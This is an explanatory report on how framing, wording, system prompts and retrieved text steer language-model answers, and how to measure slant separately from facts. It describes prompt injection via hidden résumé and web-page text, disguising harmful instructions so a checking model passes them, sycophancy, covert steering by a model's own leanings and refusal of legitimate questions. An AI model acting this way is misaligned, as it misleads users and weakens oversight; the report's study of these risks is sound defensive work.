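# Steering Language Model Answers Through Framing and Tone: How to Recognise, Measure and Reduce It

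## What it means to steer an answer without changing its facts

Large language models, the computer programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to text. People ask them to summarise studies or explain the news. A model can describe the same medical trial as promising, disappointing or settled science while getting every figure right. Steering means changing the slant, tone or certainty of a model's answer through the words the model receives, while the stated facts appear unchanged. Slant is how far an answer favours one side of a question. Steering can be deliberate, as when a company writes instructions that favour its own product, or accidental, as when a hopeful patient words a question hopefully.

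Engineers also use "steering" to mean a different technique, activation steering, which edits the model's internals rather than the text. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, added a list of numbers to the intermediate values that three small models computed while writing. They targeted one behaviour at a time, such as a preference for immediate reward, and found that formality, ambiguity and the use of evidence also changed. This technique requires access to the model's internals, while steering through words only requires a way to give the model text.

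### What goes into an answer

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how probable each possible next token is, given all the text so far. The software then picks one of the likely tokens, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, don't change while it writes. So when a model gives two different answers to the same question, the cause is either the random picks or a difference in the input text.

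That text is usually much longer than the question. A chat service can put together:

- the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the operator (the business or developer that sets up the service) and which users usually do not see;
- the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies;
- memory, meaning notes that the service has kept from the same user's past conversations;
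- retrieved text, meaning web pages or documents that the service fetches and places before the model to answer from.

Most system prompts are mundane. For example, the legal-affairs outlet Lawfare quotes an instruction from the prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to stop using bullet points and bold type when a person asks for that. Anthropic publishes these prompts, but other laboratories keep theirs private, so outsiders often cannot check whether a service's prompt includes a line about tone or a favoured product.

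All these parts reach the model as one sequence, and developers train models to rank them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* puts the platform (OpenAI itself) first, the developer second and the user third, and lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among its aims. But the model learns this ranking in training, and nothing in the software enforces it. This leaves room for prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an outsider as an instruction. Job applicants, for example, have hidden white-on-white sentences in their résumés for the software that rates them. Retrieved text can also shift an answer without containing an instruction, because its tone is overly enthusiastic or gloomy.

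### Why wording alone can change the result

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, isolated the effect of wording by changing only the instruction. Their models had to judge whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. On pairs that do contradict each other, Qwen3-4B chose the right label 81% of the time after a neutral instruction, 97% after one that emphasised contradiction, and 54% after one that stressed uncertainty. These were small models, and labelling sentence pairs is very different from answering in a chat, but little besides the instruction could explain the difference in accuracy.

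The wording of a question can also change the conclusion of a whole answer while the evidence it cites stays nearly the same. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed sets of trial summaries and asked questions in a positive form ("How effective is X for Y?") or a negative one ("How ineffective is X for Y?"). A model judge (a language model used to score or label other texts) recorded the direction of each answer's conclusion. Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, while an answer to the positive form and an answer to the negative form agreed 72.0% of the time. The studies and figures cited overlapped almost as much in both cases. The effect of about four percentage points is small compared with the 24% of pairs that disagreed with no change of wording.

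One likely reason models do this is that they learn from human writing, where a question about how ineffective something is tends to precede a list of failures. Another is sycophancy, a model's tendency to move its answer toward what the user seems to believe or want. Companies train models partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) argues that sycophancy and framing effects should be kept separate, because sycophancy responds to social pressure, whereas a framing effect comes from an assumption built into the question. In its example, a user wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed. The model answers yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "Is this a consumer question?", although only the first label is right and nobody voiced an opinion or pushed back. The distinction is sound, but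 a single answer from a live service is rarely enough to tell which of the two produced it.

### Two meanings of framing

Framing means presenting the same information so that one interpretation of it stands out. Psychologists and media scholars disagree about how much of the information must stay the same.

Psychologists use a strict version of framing, in which the wording changes but the facts stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of 152 respondents, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another 155 respondents chose between the same programmes described by deaths, where either 400 people would die for certain or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this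 group took the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman call the two problems "effectively identical", and they are, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die.

Later researchers have doubted whether readers take the descriptions as equivalent. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* notes that "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, while the risky option states both outcomes. Adding the missing outcome greatly changes the effect. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* notes that people rate a course more highly when told it has a 60% success rate than when told it has a 40% failure rate, although each figure implies the other. *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims* describes one explanation, "information leakage", in which the choice of frame can reveal what the speaker favours and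 listeners pick up on it. On that account, their response need not be a mistake.

Both doubts carry over to language models. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, put a voting problem to 82 models in two wordings. Anyone who picks option A survives, and anyone who picks option B dies unless enough other people also pick B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the wording centred on the individual's survival, and in 68.8% when it centred on the majority's choice. The two prompts share a payoff table, but only the first states outright that whoever picks A will survive. The reader of the second has to infer it. Some of the 64.5-point difference may come from that missing sentence rather than from framing in the strict sense.

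A user's wording can also leak their beliefs. Asking whether a drug "does not work," for example, reveals a doubt. A model can reasonably respond to that doubt with a fuller explanation or a gentler tone, but not by reporting a different trial result.

Media scholars use "framing" in the looser sense. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selection and salience. A writer picks some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable by placing them early, repeating them or tying them to familiar symbols, which promotes a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. Entman cites survey research on AIDS in which a majority of the public supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The two questions are not logically equivalent. *Effects of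 News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* gives the usual names: equivalence framing for different descriptions of identical facts, and emphasis framing for different selections of true facts.

Steering can change four things in an answer, namely its wording, its selection and order of facts, its emotional tone, and its expressed certainty. Describing the same quantity in different words is equivalence framing, provided the reader can work back from one description to the other. Selecting and ordering facts is emphasis framing. Emotional tone mostly belongs there too, because a word like "encouraging" or "sobering" adds no figure but supplies the verdict that Entman counts as part of a frame. Expressed certainty, meaning how sure an answer sounds or claims to be, fits neither category well, because "may help" and "helps" are different claims and one of them can be wrong given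 the evidence.

### One trial, four answers

In an imaginary randomised trial, 12 of 100 treated patients and 20 of 100 untreated patients relapse. A patient asks a model whether the treatment works.

| Version | Answer | What a reader is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Of 100 treated patients, 12 relapsed, against 20 of 100 untreated. With groups this small, chance could explain the gap." | It may well help somewhat, and more evidence would be useful. |
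| Favourable | "Good news: there were 40% fewer relapses with the treatment." | The benefit is large. Some readers will think it spares 40 patients in every 100. |
| Dismissive | "Relapse rates differed by only 8 points, and most untreated patients stayed well anyway." | It is hardly worth taking. |
| Over-certain | "The treatment prevents relapse. The trial proved it: 12 of 100 against 20 of 100." | The matter is closed. |

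The favourable and dismissive answers use the same two relapse rates, 12% and 20%. Dividing 12 by 20 gives a risk ratio of 0.6, which *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes as a "40% relative reduction". Subtracting 12% from 20% gives a risk difference of 8 percentage points. One divided by 0.08 is 12.5, so doctors would need to treat about 13 people to prevent one relapse. A writer could also compare the patients who stayed well, 88 against 80, and report a 10% improvement. Anyone who has the two original counts can derive all of these figures. The words "good news", "only" and "anyway" add tone to them.

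Neither relative nor absolute figures are neutral in every case, so the fairest short answer gives both. *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026) uses the example of endocrine (hormone-related) therapy for breast cancer, which offers a substantial relative reduction in deaths. For a woman whose risk was low to begin with, the absolute benefit can still be too small to justify the side effects. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) describes a campaign that cuts sudden infant death from 0.04% to 0.02%. The campaign has prevented half of these deaths, but reporting only a drop of 0.02 percentage points obscures this achievement.

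The over-certain answer gives both counts, but it is the worst of the four. With 100 patients in each group, the standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of no treatment to about 18 points in favour of treatment. The result favours treatment but does not prove a benefit. "Proved" is therefore false confidence, which means expressing more certainty than the answer's chance of being right. This damages calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often answers turn out correct. A checker who compared only the figures in the neutral and over-certain answers would miss the problem, because the figures are identical.

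### When a true answer leaves something out

We can check whether an answer's facts are unchanged only after deciding which facts count. The phrase "40% fewer relapses" would also be true if 12 patients in one group of 100,000 and 20 in another had relapsed, a difference of 0.008 percentage points. Similarly, "8 points" could describe a fall from 90% to 82%. A reader who gets one of these phrases without the counts learns less than the trial showed, even though the phrase is true.

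Suppose the trial also recorded severe nausea in 15 treated patients and 3 untreated ones. Every figure in the table is still correct, but none of the four answers, including the neutral one, gives the patient enough information to decide. Entman holds that "most frames are defined by what they omit as well as include". His example is American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War, which offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions first with war likely later. The coverage left out negotiation, so even if every report was accurate, readers would not have seen it presented as an option.

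Omission and wording are hard to separate, even when researchers try. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two versions of cancer-trial abstracts, the original with spin (language that oversells the treatment) and an edited one without it. In one pair, both versions give the same main result, a hazard ratio (a comparison of how fast the disease progressed) of 0.92, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.14. That is compatible with anything from a useful benefit to some harm. In the spun abstract, treatment A is "as effective as" its comparator, while in the edited one it is "not more effective". But the edited abstract also restores the death rates that the spun one left out, 35.4% against 33.5%, and drops a flattering secondary measure. A reader or a model that responds differently to the two versions may therefore be reacting to the wording or to the change in which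 results are reported.

Every short answer leaves something out, so an omission alone is weak evidence of steering. The evidence is much stronger when the model repeatedly includes a fact from the source under one wording of the prompt and omits it under another, and that fact would change the reader's decision. Testers should record these omissions separately from changes of adjectives, because they affect which facts the reader gets as well as the tone.

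## Telling persuasion by a model from manipulation of its output

When an answer leans one way, the first step is to identify who is influencing whom. In persuasion by a model, the model influences the reader. For example, someone asks whether to rent or buy a home, and the model's answer persuades them to buy. In manipulation of a model's output, someone else changes what the model writes and so reaches the reader through it. A mortgage broker, for instance, might fill a web page with phrases that a model is likely to repeat.

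Persuasion by a model and manipulation of its output can happen at once. Suppose the broker's page also hides an instruction to recommend a particular loan, and the model follows it by building a case around the baby that the user mentioned three messages earlier. The persuasion came from the model, although the broker supplied its aim. Removing the page would fix this answer, but the model could still use a user's family to pressure them into a decision, and another outsider could exploit that.

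### Four sources of a slant

A slant in an answer can come from the user, the operator, an outsider, or the model's own tendency to favour one side however people word the question.

| Source | Aim | Channel | What the reader knows and agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Often none, since many people word a question hopefully without noticing. Sometimes a slant is what they want. | The question and the conversation so far | Knows the words, though perhaps not their effect. Agreed to a slant only if they asked for one. |
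| Operator | To sell something, keep a house style or avoid controversy | The system prompt, and the choice of documents the service can retrieve | Usually knows which company runs the service, but cannot see its instructions. Agreed at most to general terms of use. |
| Outsider | To win customers or votes, protect a reputation, or commit fraud | Retrieved text, hidden instructions, or notes planted in the service's memory | Often does not know that the outsider's text reached the model. Agreed to nothing. |
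| The model's own leanings | Possibly nobody's | The model's parameters, which training set | Rarely hears that the model has a leaning, so cannot agree to it. |

The model's own leanings are not steering as defined here, because they do not come from the input. Testers still have to measure them, or they may blame a system prompt or a web page for a slant the model would have shown anyway.

### Questions that sort a case

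Four questions separate most cases:

1. Whose words caused the shift? A tester can reword or remove one part of the input at a time, repeating each version because answers also vary by chance. A slant that survives every change probably comes from the model.
2. Whose aim does the shift serve?
3. Could the reader know about it, from the answer itself and while reading it? A line deep in the terms of use barely counts.
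4. Would the reader object on finding out?

Only the first of these can be tested by experiment. The others need judgement, and philosophers' accounts of manipulation help with some of it. On one account, manipulation is covert influence, which works because the target does not notice it. On another, it bypasses reason by moving people through fear, flattery or habit. On a third, the trickery account, the manipulator gets someone to make a mistake, such as believing something false or worrying about the wrong thing.

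When a user asks for the strongest case for a four-day working week, the request causes the slant in the answer, the slant serves the user's purpose, and the user knows about it, so it isn't manipulation under any of the accounts. But if the user forwards the answer to a manager as "what the AI thinks", the manager can't see the request and would probably object to the slant. Whether an answer is manipulative therefore has to be judged again whenever it gets a new reader.

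An operator's cheerful house style is harder to classify. The covert-influence account doesn't clearly settle the case, because the reader can notice the cheerful tone but can't see the instruction behind it. The idea of bypassing reason doesn't settle it either, since a warm manner works on feelings and we don't usually call a friendly nurse manipulative. The trickery account is more useful. In the imaginary relapse trial, a cheerful answer could add a kind greeting before the two counts, or it could say "good news" where the neutral version warned that chance might explain the gap. Only the second would lead the patient into a mistake or be likely to draw an objection.

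An undisclosed commercial slant is the easiest case to classify as manipulation. Suppose a shopping assistant follows a hidden instruction to favour the operator's own brand, and everything it says about that brand is true. Readers cannot know about the instruction, and most would object to it if they did. Even the account of manipulation as trickery applies, because readers mistake an advertisement for neutral advice.

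The three accounts are weakest on web pages that are persuasive but honest. Suppose a charity argues openly for its cause, and a model retrieves the page and repeats its language in an answer that sounds neutral. Anyone reading the page directly would have seen that it was advocacy, but the model's reader gets the slant with no sign of where it came from. All three accounts are about what an influencer did to a target, but here the charity hid nothing and tricked nobody, and the fault lies in how the model relayed the page. That fault does at least show up at the third sorting question, and the model can fix it by writing "the charity argues that".

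People also disagree about how much emotion persuasion may use. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* reports that the legal researcher Théo Antunes treats persuasion as convincing someone by logical reasoning. The European Commission's guidelines are more permissive. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), they treat a presentation that "appeals to reason and emotions" as lawful persuasion if it also explains what the AI system is for and how it works. The Commission's approach is more workable, since a test of pure logic would rule out a doctor's advice to stop smoking.

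### When the model's own side shapes its advice

In *Advising or Convincing?*, an Amazon study published in November 2026, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues separated the user's influence on advice from the model's own leaning. They wrote 220 questions without an agreed answer: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. Each question came with two opposing one-sentence positions.

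Six models first had to pick a side, six times per question, and the side they picked more often counted as the model's own. The researchers dropped the 13 of 1,320 combinations of model and question that split evenly. They then put the same questions in fresh conversations, in three other forms:

- advocacy, where the user asks for the strongest argument for a given side;
- hypothetical, where the user has "been asked" the question, leans toward one side and wants help thinking it through;
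- advice, where the user has to make the decision and again leans toward one side.

Every model answered each form three times for each side. Two model judges scored the stance of each reply from −4 to +4 without being told which model had written it. After the researchers aligned the signs, a positive score meant that the reply favoured the model's own side.

Let *a* be the score when the user leans toward the model's side, and *b* the score when the user leans against it. The study calls (*a* + *b*)/2 the own influence and (*a* − *b*)/2 the ask influence. In this report's terms, ask influence measures steering by the user, and own influence measures the lean that remains once the user's two opposite leans cancel out. A model that always agrees with the user scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. A model that gives everyone the same verdict scores +4 both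 times, so its own influence is 4 and its ask influence is 0. In a real pair of replies about whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay, Claude Sonnet 5 scored +1.5 with a user who agreed with its side and +2.0 with one who disagreed, giving an own influence of 1.75 and an ask influence of −0.25.

In the advocacy form, all six models argued either side almost equally well, with an average ask influence of 3.87 out of 4 and an own influence near zero. They differed when the user wanted help thinking. The table gives the results for hypothetical questions, with the first three columns of figures covering public policy and the last covering all five subjects.

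| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Policy replies without a verdict | Replies criticising the user's position that state a view as the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

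Three of the models mostly sided with the user on policy. Grok argued much harder for its own position, and all six of its replies about cancelling student debt opened with "No.", whichever way the user leaned. Sonnet and Muse both rarely reached a verdict, but Muse was leaving out a strong position far more often. When forced to choose, it took one on 73% of the policy questions, compared with only 4% for Sonnet.

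Models' own influence was smallest on public policy. For every model, it was more than four times as large on the moral questions. When users said the decision was theirs, ask influence fell by about half a point on average, while own influence stayed about the same.

Few replies presented a view as the model's own: 8% of replies to hypothetical questions and 15% of advice replies. Replies to hypothetical questions criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of cases when the user disagreed with the model's side, and in 16% when the user agreed. Of the replies with this one-sided criticism, 85% did not present any view as the model's own.

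Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, a label that covers two rather different things. Readers can see at once which side Grok's "No" takes, so it isn't covert in the ordinary sense. The danger is that they mistake an opinion for an established conclusion. The label better fits Sonnet's replies on how a small team should store its code. Each reply included an offer to "pressure-test" the user's lean, and the judges scored both replies at +2 or more toward Sonnet's own choice.

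Some of the questions also have clearer right answers than the design assumes. One asks whether to stand in the aisle while a plane is still taxiing, and another asks whether an executive should secretly read a competitor's confidential files. A model may give everyone the same reply to these because that reply is right, which probably inflates its measured own influence on morals and manners.

The study has other weak points. Its judges found a disclosed view in 99% of advocacy replies, which the study cites as evidence that they could detect one. But this was an easy check, because the advocacy prompt told models to write in the first person as a sincere believer. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.98, but nobody compared them with human ratings. Each form used a single English template, and every user stated a lean. The scores also describe only the text of the replies, so experiments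 on readers would be needed to learn whether such replies change anyone's mind.

The researchers also examined the internal activations of the three models with public parameters. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on these activations to tell whether the user's lean matched the model's own side. Ministral's answers followed users' politics almost perfectly, yet the probe identified the model's own side on policy questions with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. The researchers then used activation steering to push the activations against the model's own side. Qwen's replies moved from 1.29 points in favour of its own side to 1.76 points against it. Ministral's replies also switched sides, although about half were garbled at full strength. Muse's replies barely moved in the sharper test, which pushed only when the user disagreed with the model. A random push of equal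 size had little effect. This is decent evidence that the internal signal contributes to the slant in Qwen and Ministral, but it does not extend to Grok, GPT or Sonnet.

The second sorting question has no good answer here, because the slant may serve nobody's aim. Manipulation requires someone doing the tricking on the trickery account, but anyone who defines it as covert influence can still object to Sonnet's reply about code. Pradhan and colleagues propose that a model should say when its own position is shaping its advice. That remedy makes sense on either view, so the disagreement matters less in practice.

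### Sorting answers by how they look

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, January 2026) starts from the answers rather than their sources. It defines hidden intentions as covert agendas in a model's output that can manipulate what users believe or do, and lists ten categories, each with a "manipulation goal".

Seven of the ten can occur while the stated facts stay the same. Strategic vagueness makes an answer sound less certain, while authority bias makes it sound more certain. Simulated consensus ("most people think") and emotional manipulation add pressure through tone. Commercial and political manipulation work largely by selecting what to include, and selective personalisation bias, which mirrors and flatters the user, is close to sycophancy. The other three are safetyism (refusing legitimate questions), unsafe coding practices, and disinformation and bias. These mostly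 withhold content or get it wrong, so a check for steering will not catch them, though an ordinary accuracy check may.

To show that the categories occur in practice, the researchers wrote five prompts for each, gave them to three models per category and had three people label the replies. Every model produced at least one reply that fitted the category. This shows that such replies exist, which was the researchers' only aim, but not how common they are. It is also weak evidence of any intention. In their example of commercial manipulation, a very small model asked to choose between two makes of car wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet", which may just as well be a glitch. A reply can look like advertising when nobody has paid for it, so the four questions are still needed to establish whose aim it serves.

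The researchers also created hidden intentions in two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama3.2-3B. They left the models unmodified and used routing instructions to switch a behaviour on for chosen topics. They used 4,000 prompts, half of which triggered the behaviour. Simple classifiers trained to spot the behaviour did badly when it appeared in an unfamiliar context. For several categories, their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell below 0.15. Language models used as judges also became unreliable when they did not know in advance what to look for.

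This problem is worse when manipulation is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 answers are manipulative, and that a detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag about 500 honest answers, so fewer than 2 in 100 flags will be correct. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI are hard to enforce by inspecting outputs. That is convincing if an auditor has only the answers. An auditor who can also vary the system prompt or the retrieved text is in a better position, because they can compare answers across versions without having to recognise manipulation by reading them.

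### How security catalogues file the outsider's case

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, includes an entry called *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* (AML.T0067). It describes an adversary who uses prompts to make a model's response look trustworthy, so that users don't notice the attack. The adversary may alter the wording of the response, or the citations, links, suggested next steps and details about retrieved documents that accompany it.

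Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Traps*, from Google DeepMind, classify attacks by the part of an AI agent that they target. (An agent is a model that takes actions, such as browsing or buying, as well as answering.) Their class of "semantic manipulation" targets reasoning, and they define it as working without overt commands. It has three members:

- biased phrasing and framing, which fills a source with emotional or authoritative language, such as "the industry-standard solution";
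- evasion of oversight, which presents a harmful instruction as an exercise or a lesson so that a checking model lets it through;
- persona hyperstition, in which descriptions of a model's personality circulate online, reach the model through retrieval or training, and lead it to behave as described.

Only biased phrasing is clearly steering as the term is used here. Evasion of oversight is a poor fit for the class it is placed in, because it contains an instruction.

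The two catalogues therefore classify the outsider's case differently. A page with a hidden instruction to praise a product's security belongs under AML.T0067 if it makes the answer look more trustworthy, but Franklin and colleagues put it in a separate class, content injection. They cite an experiment on 280 web pages in which hidden instructions changed between 15% and 29% of summaries, depending on the model. A slanted page with no instruction in it fits semantic manipulation but not the MITRE entry, which refers to prompts. A team that searches its logs only for planted instructions will miss such a page.

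The evidence for biased phrasing is also less direct. The experiments that Franklin and colleagues cite include maths problems in which the word "more" or "less" pulled models toward a matching answer, and shopping agents that chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. These experiments show that models respond to wording, but not that a seller can reliably exploit it. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin saying that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper itself describes some types, including attacks on the human who supervises an agent, as more theoretical.

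Both catalogues cover only influence by an adversary, so they leave out an operator's hidden slant, a user's hopeful wording and the model's own leanings. They also offer little help in telling an attack from ordinary advertising, since many honest companies call their product the industry standard. To decide whether a page that makes this claim is an attack, an investigator has to ask whom the author wrote it for and whether readers would object.

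### What the law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI, but its reach is narrow. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
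2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The three techniques in the second condition correspond roughly to the three philosophical accounts: covert influence, influence that bypasses reason, and trickery. The fourth condition excludes most steering. A hidden slant toward the operator's own headphones costs the buyer a little money and almost certainly falls outside the ban, but a slant that leads a patient to give up an effective treatment could be covered.

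Under the guidelines, manipulation need not be intentional, since a system may have learned it from its training data or from human feedback. Merely incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider took suitable precautions, so it is arguable whether the prohibition covers models like those in the advice study. The guidelines base the meaning of "material distortion" on consumer law, under which the EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision, so accurate facts are not a complete defence. Consumer law also applies directly and does not require significant harm, which makes it the likelier remedy for an undisclosed commercial slant. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

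The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to it, lists eleven changes, none to Article 5(1)(a). The amendment added prohibitions on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The European Commission's *AI Act* page treats these two additions as one and now counts nine prohibited practices, while the independent guide counts ten.

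Article 50 of the Act separately requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. Its transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to a note by the law firm COBALT, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Such a notice does not settle the third sorting question, because a reader can know that a machine wrote the answer without knowing that the answer is slanted.

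### What developers let operators do

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, has no threshold of harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes a small set of hard rules, which nobody can override, from a larger set of defaults, which operators and users can override. For instance, a user who asks the model to mock them should generally get what they asked for, despite a default against abuse. The same reasoning applies when a user asks for a one-sided brief.

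Operators have less freedom over slant than over style. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, which summarises the February 2025 version, they may adjust how the model communicates, set content preferences and define specialised roles, but they may not have it pretend to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. OpenAI can withdraw access from operators who break its policies. These rules allow the cheerful house style but not the undisclosed commercial slant. A shop's assistant that introduces itself as such would seem to be acceptable, since it doesn't pretend to be neutral.

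The rule for outsiders is simpler. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the same version, puts untrusted data at the bottom of the order of authority, "ignored by default". A model can ignore an instruction on a web page and still use the page, but it cannot ignore the page's wording in the same way, because the wording carries the facts it needs. The rule therefore covers the broker's hidden instruction but not the charity's persuasive prose.

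## Measuring slant and tone while the facts stay fixed

Anyone who suspects steering has to show that the slant or tone of the answers changed with the wording while their facts stayed the same. No single score can show both. The over-certain answer about the relapse trial passes a check of its figures, and a cheerful answer that gives every figure can get the same slant score as one that leaves out half of them.

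Testers therefore score content and presentation separately. They use paired prompts, which differ only in the wording under test, and work through five steps:

1. List the atomic facts that a good answer needs. An atomic fact is one statement that can be right or wrong by itself.
2. Put each version of the prompt to the model many times, in fresh conversations.
3. Check which of the listed facts each answer states.
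4. Score the slant and the tone of each answer, on separate scales.
5. Compare the answers to the two versions.

### Checking the facts

For the relapse trial, a reasonable list has five facts:

- fewer treated than untreated patients relapsed;
- 12 of 100 treated patients relapsed;
- 20 of 100 untreated patients relapsed;
- chance could explain the gap;
- severe nausea was more common with the treatment (15 patients against 3).

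Fact coverage is the share of the facts on this list that an answer states. The tester should write the list from the source before reading any answers, or the list will end up containing whatever the answers mention.

One person can check a few hundred answers by hand. For larger sets, testers use an entailment model, which assesses whether one text follows from another. These models handle paraphrase but can make mistakes when a fact requires arithmetic, such as inferring from "88 of 100 treated patients stayed well" that 12 relapsed. Their results can also depend on the instructions they are given, as Kim and colleagues showed in their sentence-pair test. Testers should therefore use the same instruction for every answer and check a sample by hand.

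Coverage doesn't detect claims that an answer adds. For example, it misses "The trial proved it", which is not on the list and which the trial doesn't support. To catch such additions, the tester splits each answer into single statements and checks each one against the source.

Rewritten source texts, such as sober and enthusiastic versions of a web page that a tester shows the model, need the same checks, because a model told to keep the facts may still change them. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had four models rewrite persuasive passages while keeping to the original content. Two annotators checked 400 of the English rewrites, and both accepted 88.2% as faithful to the facts, persuasive and true to the instruction. Both accepted 97.7% on the persuasion criteria alone, so most of the failures were factual, though usually minor.

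### The steering effect

With the facts checked, the main calculation is a subtraction:

*Steering effect = mean slant under the test wording − mean slant under the neutral wording*

Testers report it beside a second difference:

*Coverage change = mean fact coverage under the test wording − mean fact coverage under the neutral wording*

Subtracting the neutral score removes any leaning the model shows under both wordings. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction for labels. Their "bias shift" is how much more often a model chooses a label when the prompt emphasises it than when the prompt is neutral. In a claim-checking task, they also scored a model's selection of evidence separately from its verdict, again keeping content apart from conclusion.

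The table applies this to the four relapse-trial answers. The fact counts come from the answers, but the slant and tone scores are invented. Slant runs from −4 (against the treatment) to +4 (for it), and tone runs from −2 (gloomy) to +2 (cheerful).

| Answer | Facts stated, of 5 | Slant (invented) | Tone (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Favourable | 1 | +3 | +2 |
| Dismissive | 1 | −2 | −1 |
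| Over-certain | 3 | +3 | 0 |

The dismissive answer only implies the one fact it gets credit for. It mentions that the rates "differed" but omits which group did better, so a strict entailment model might not credit it with any facts.

Suppose a neutral question, asked four times, produces the neutral answer three times and the dismissive one once. The mean slant is −0.5, and the answers state 3.25 facts on average. A hopeful question, also asked four times, produces the favourable answer twice, the over-certain one once and the neutral one once. The mean slant is now 2.25, and the answers state 2.25 facts on average. The steering effect is 2.25 − (−0.5) = 2.75 points, and coverage falls by one fact out of five, or 20 percentage points. This is not a pure framing effect, because the hopeful wording reduced the number of facts stated as well as changing the slant.

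In a cleaner case, the hopeful question produces "Good news: 12 of 100 treated patients relapsed, against 20 of 100 untreated, though chance could explain the gap." This answer states the same four facts as the neutral one, so coverage is unchanged. If judges score it at +1, the steering effect relative to the neutral answer is one point, due entirely to presentation.

Omission can produce the reverse pattern. Suppose the neutral and hopeful questions both get the neutral answer, but only the reply to the neutral question adds a sentence about nausea. Both replies are flat in tone, so a judge could reasonably give each a slant of 0. The steering effect is then zero, but coverage falls from five facts to four. A tester who measured only slant would miss that the hopeful patient was not told the fact most likely to change the decision. Coverage counts every fact equally, so the tester should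 also report which facts were left out.

Four answers per wording are far too few in practice, because a model's answers to the same question vary by chance. One safeguard is to run the neutral wording in two batches and compare their mean scores. A steering effect no larger than the difference between those means may be due to chance. The mean can also hide a real effect when a wording raises some scores and lowers others, so the spread of scores matters too.

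### Comparing the instruments

The subtraction is only as good as the slant scores that go into it. Testers have four main ways to get them.

| Instrument | What it produces | How it can fail on the relapse trial |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier | Positive, neutral or negative, judged from the words | "Most untreated patients stayed well" sounds positive, although it argues against the treatment. |
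| Stance label | For, against or neutral towards a named target | "Good news" and "the trial proved it" both count as "for", so the difference in certainty disappears. |
| Frame annotation by people | What a text stresses, and sometimes which side that helps | Annotators work slowly, disagree, and cannot notice the missing nausea unless they know the trial. |
| Model judge with a rubric | A graded score, often with reasons | The judge may mistake a confident answer for a well-supported one. |

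Sentiment classifiers cost little to run and give the same text the same label every time. They are better for measuring tone than slant, because an accurate account of a bad event will sound negative whichever side it favours.

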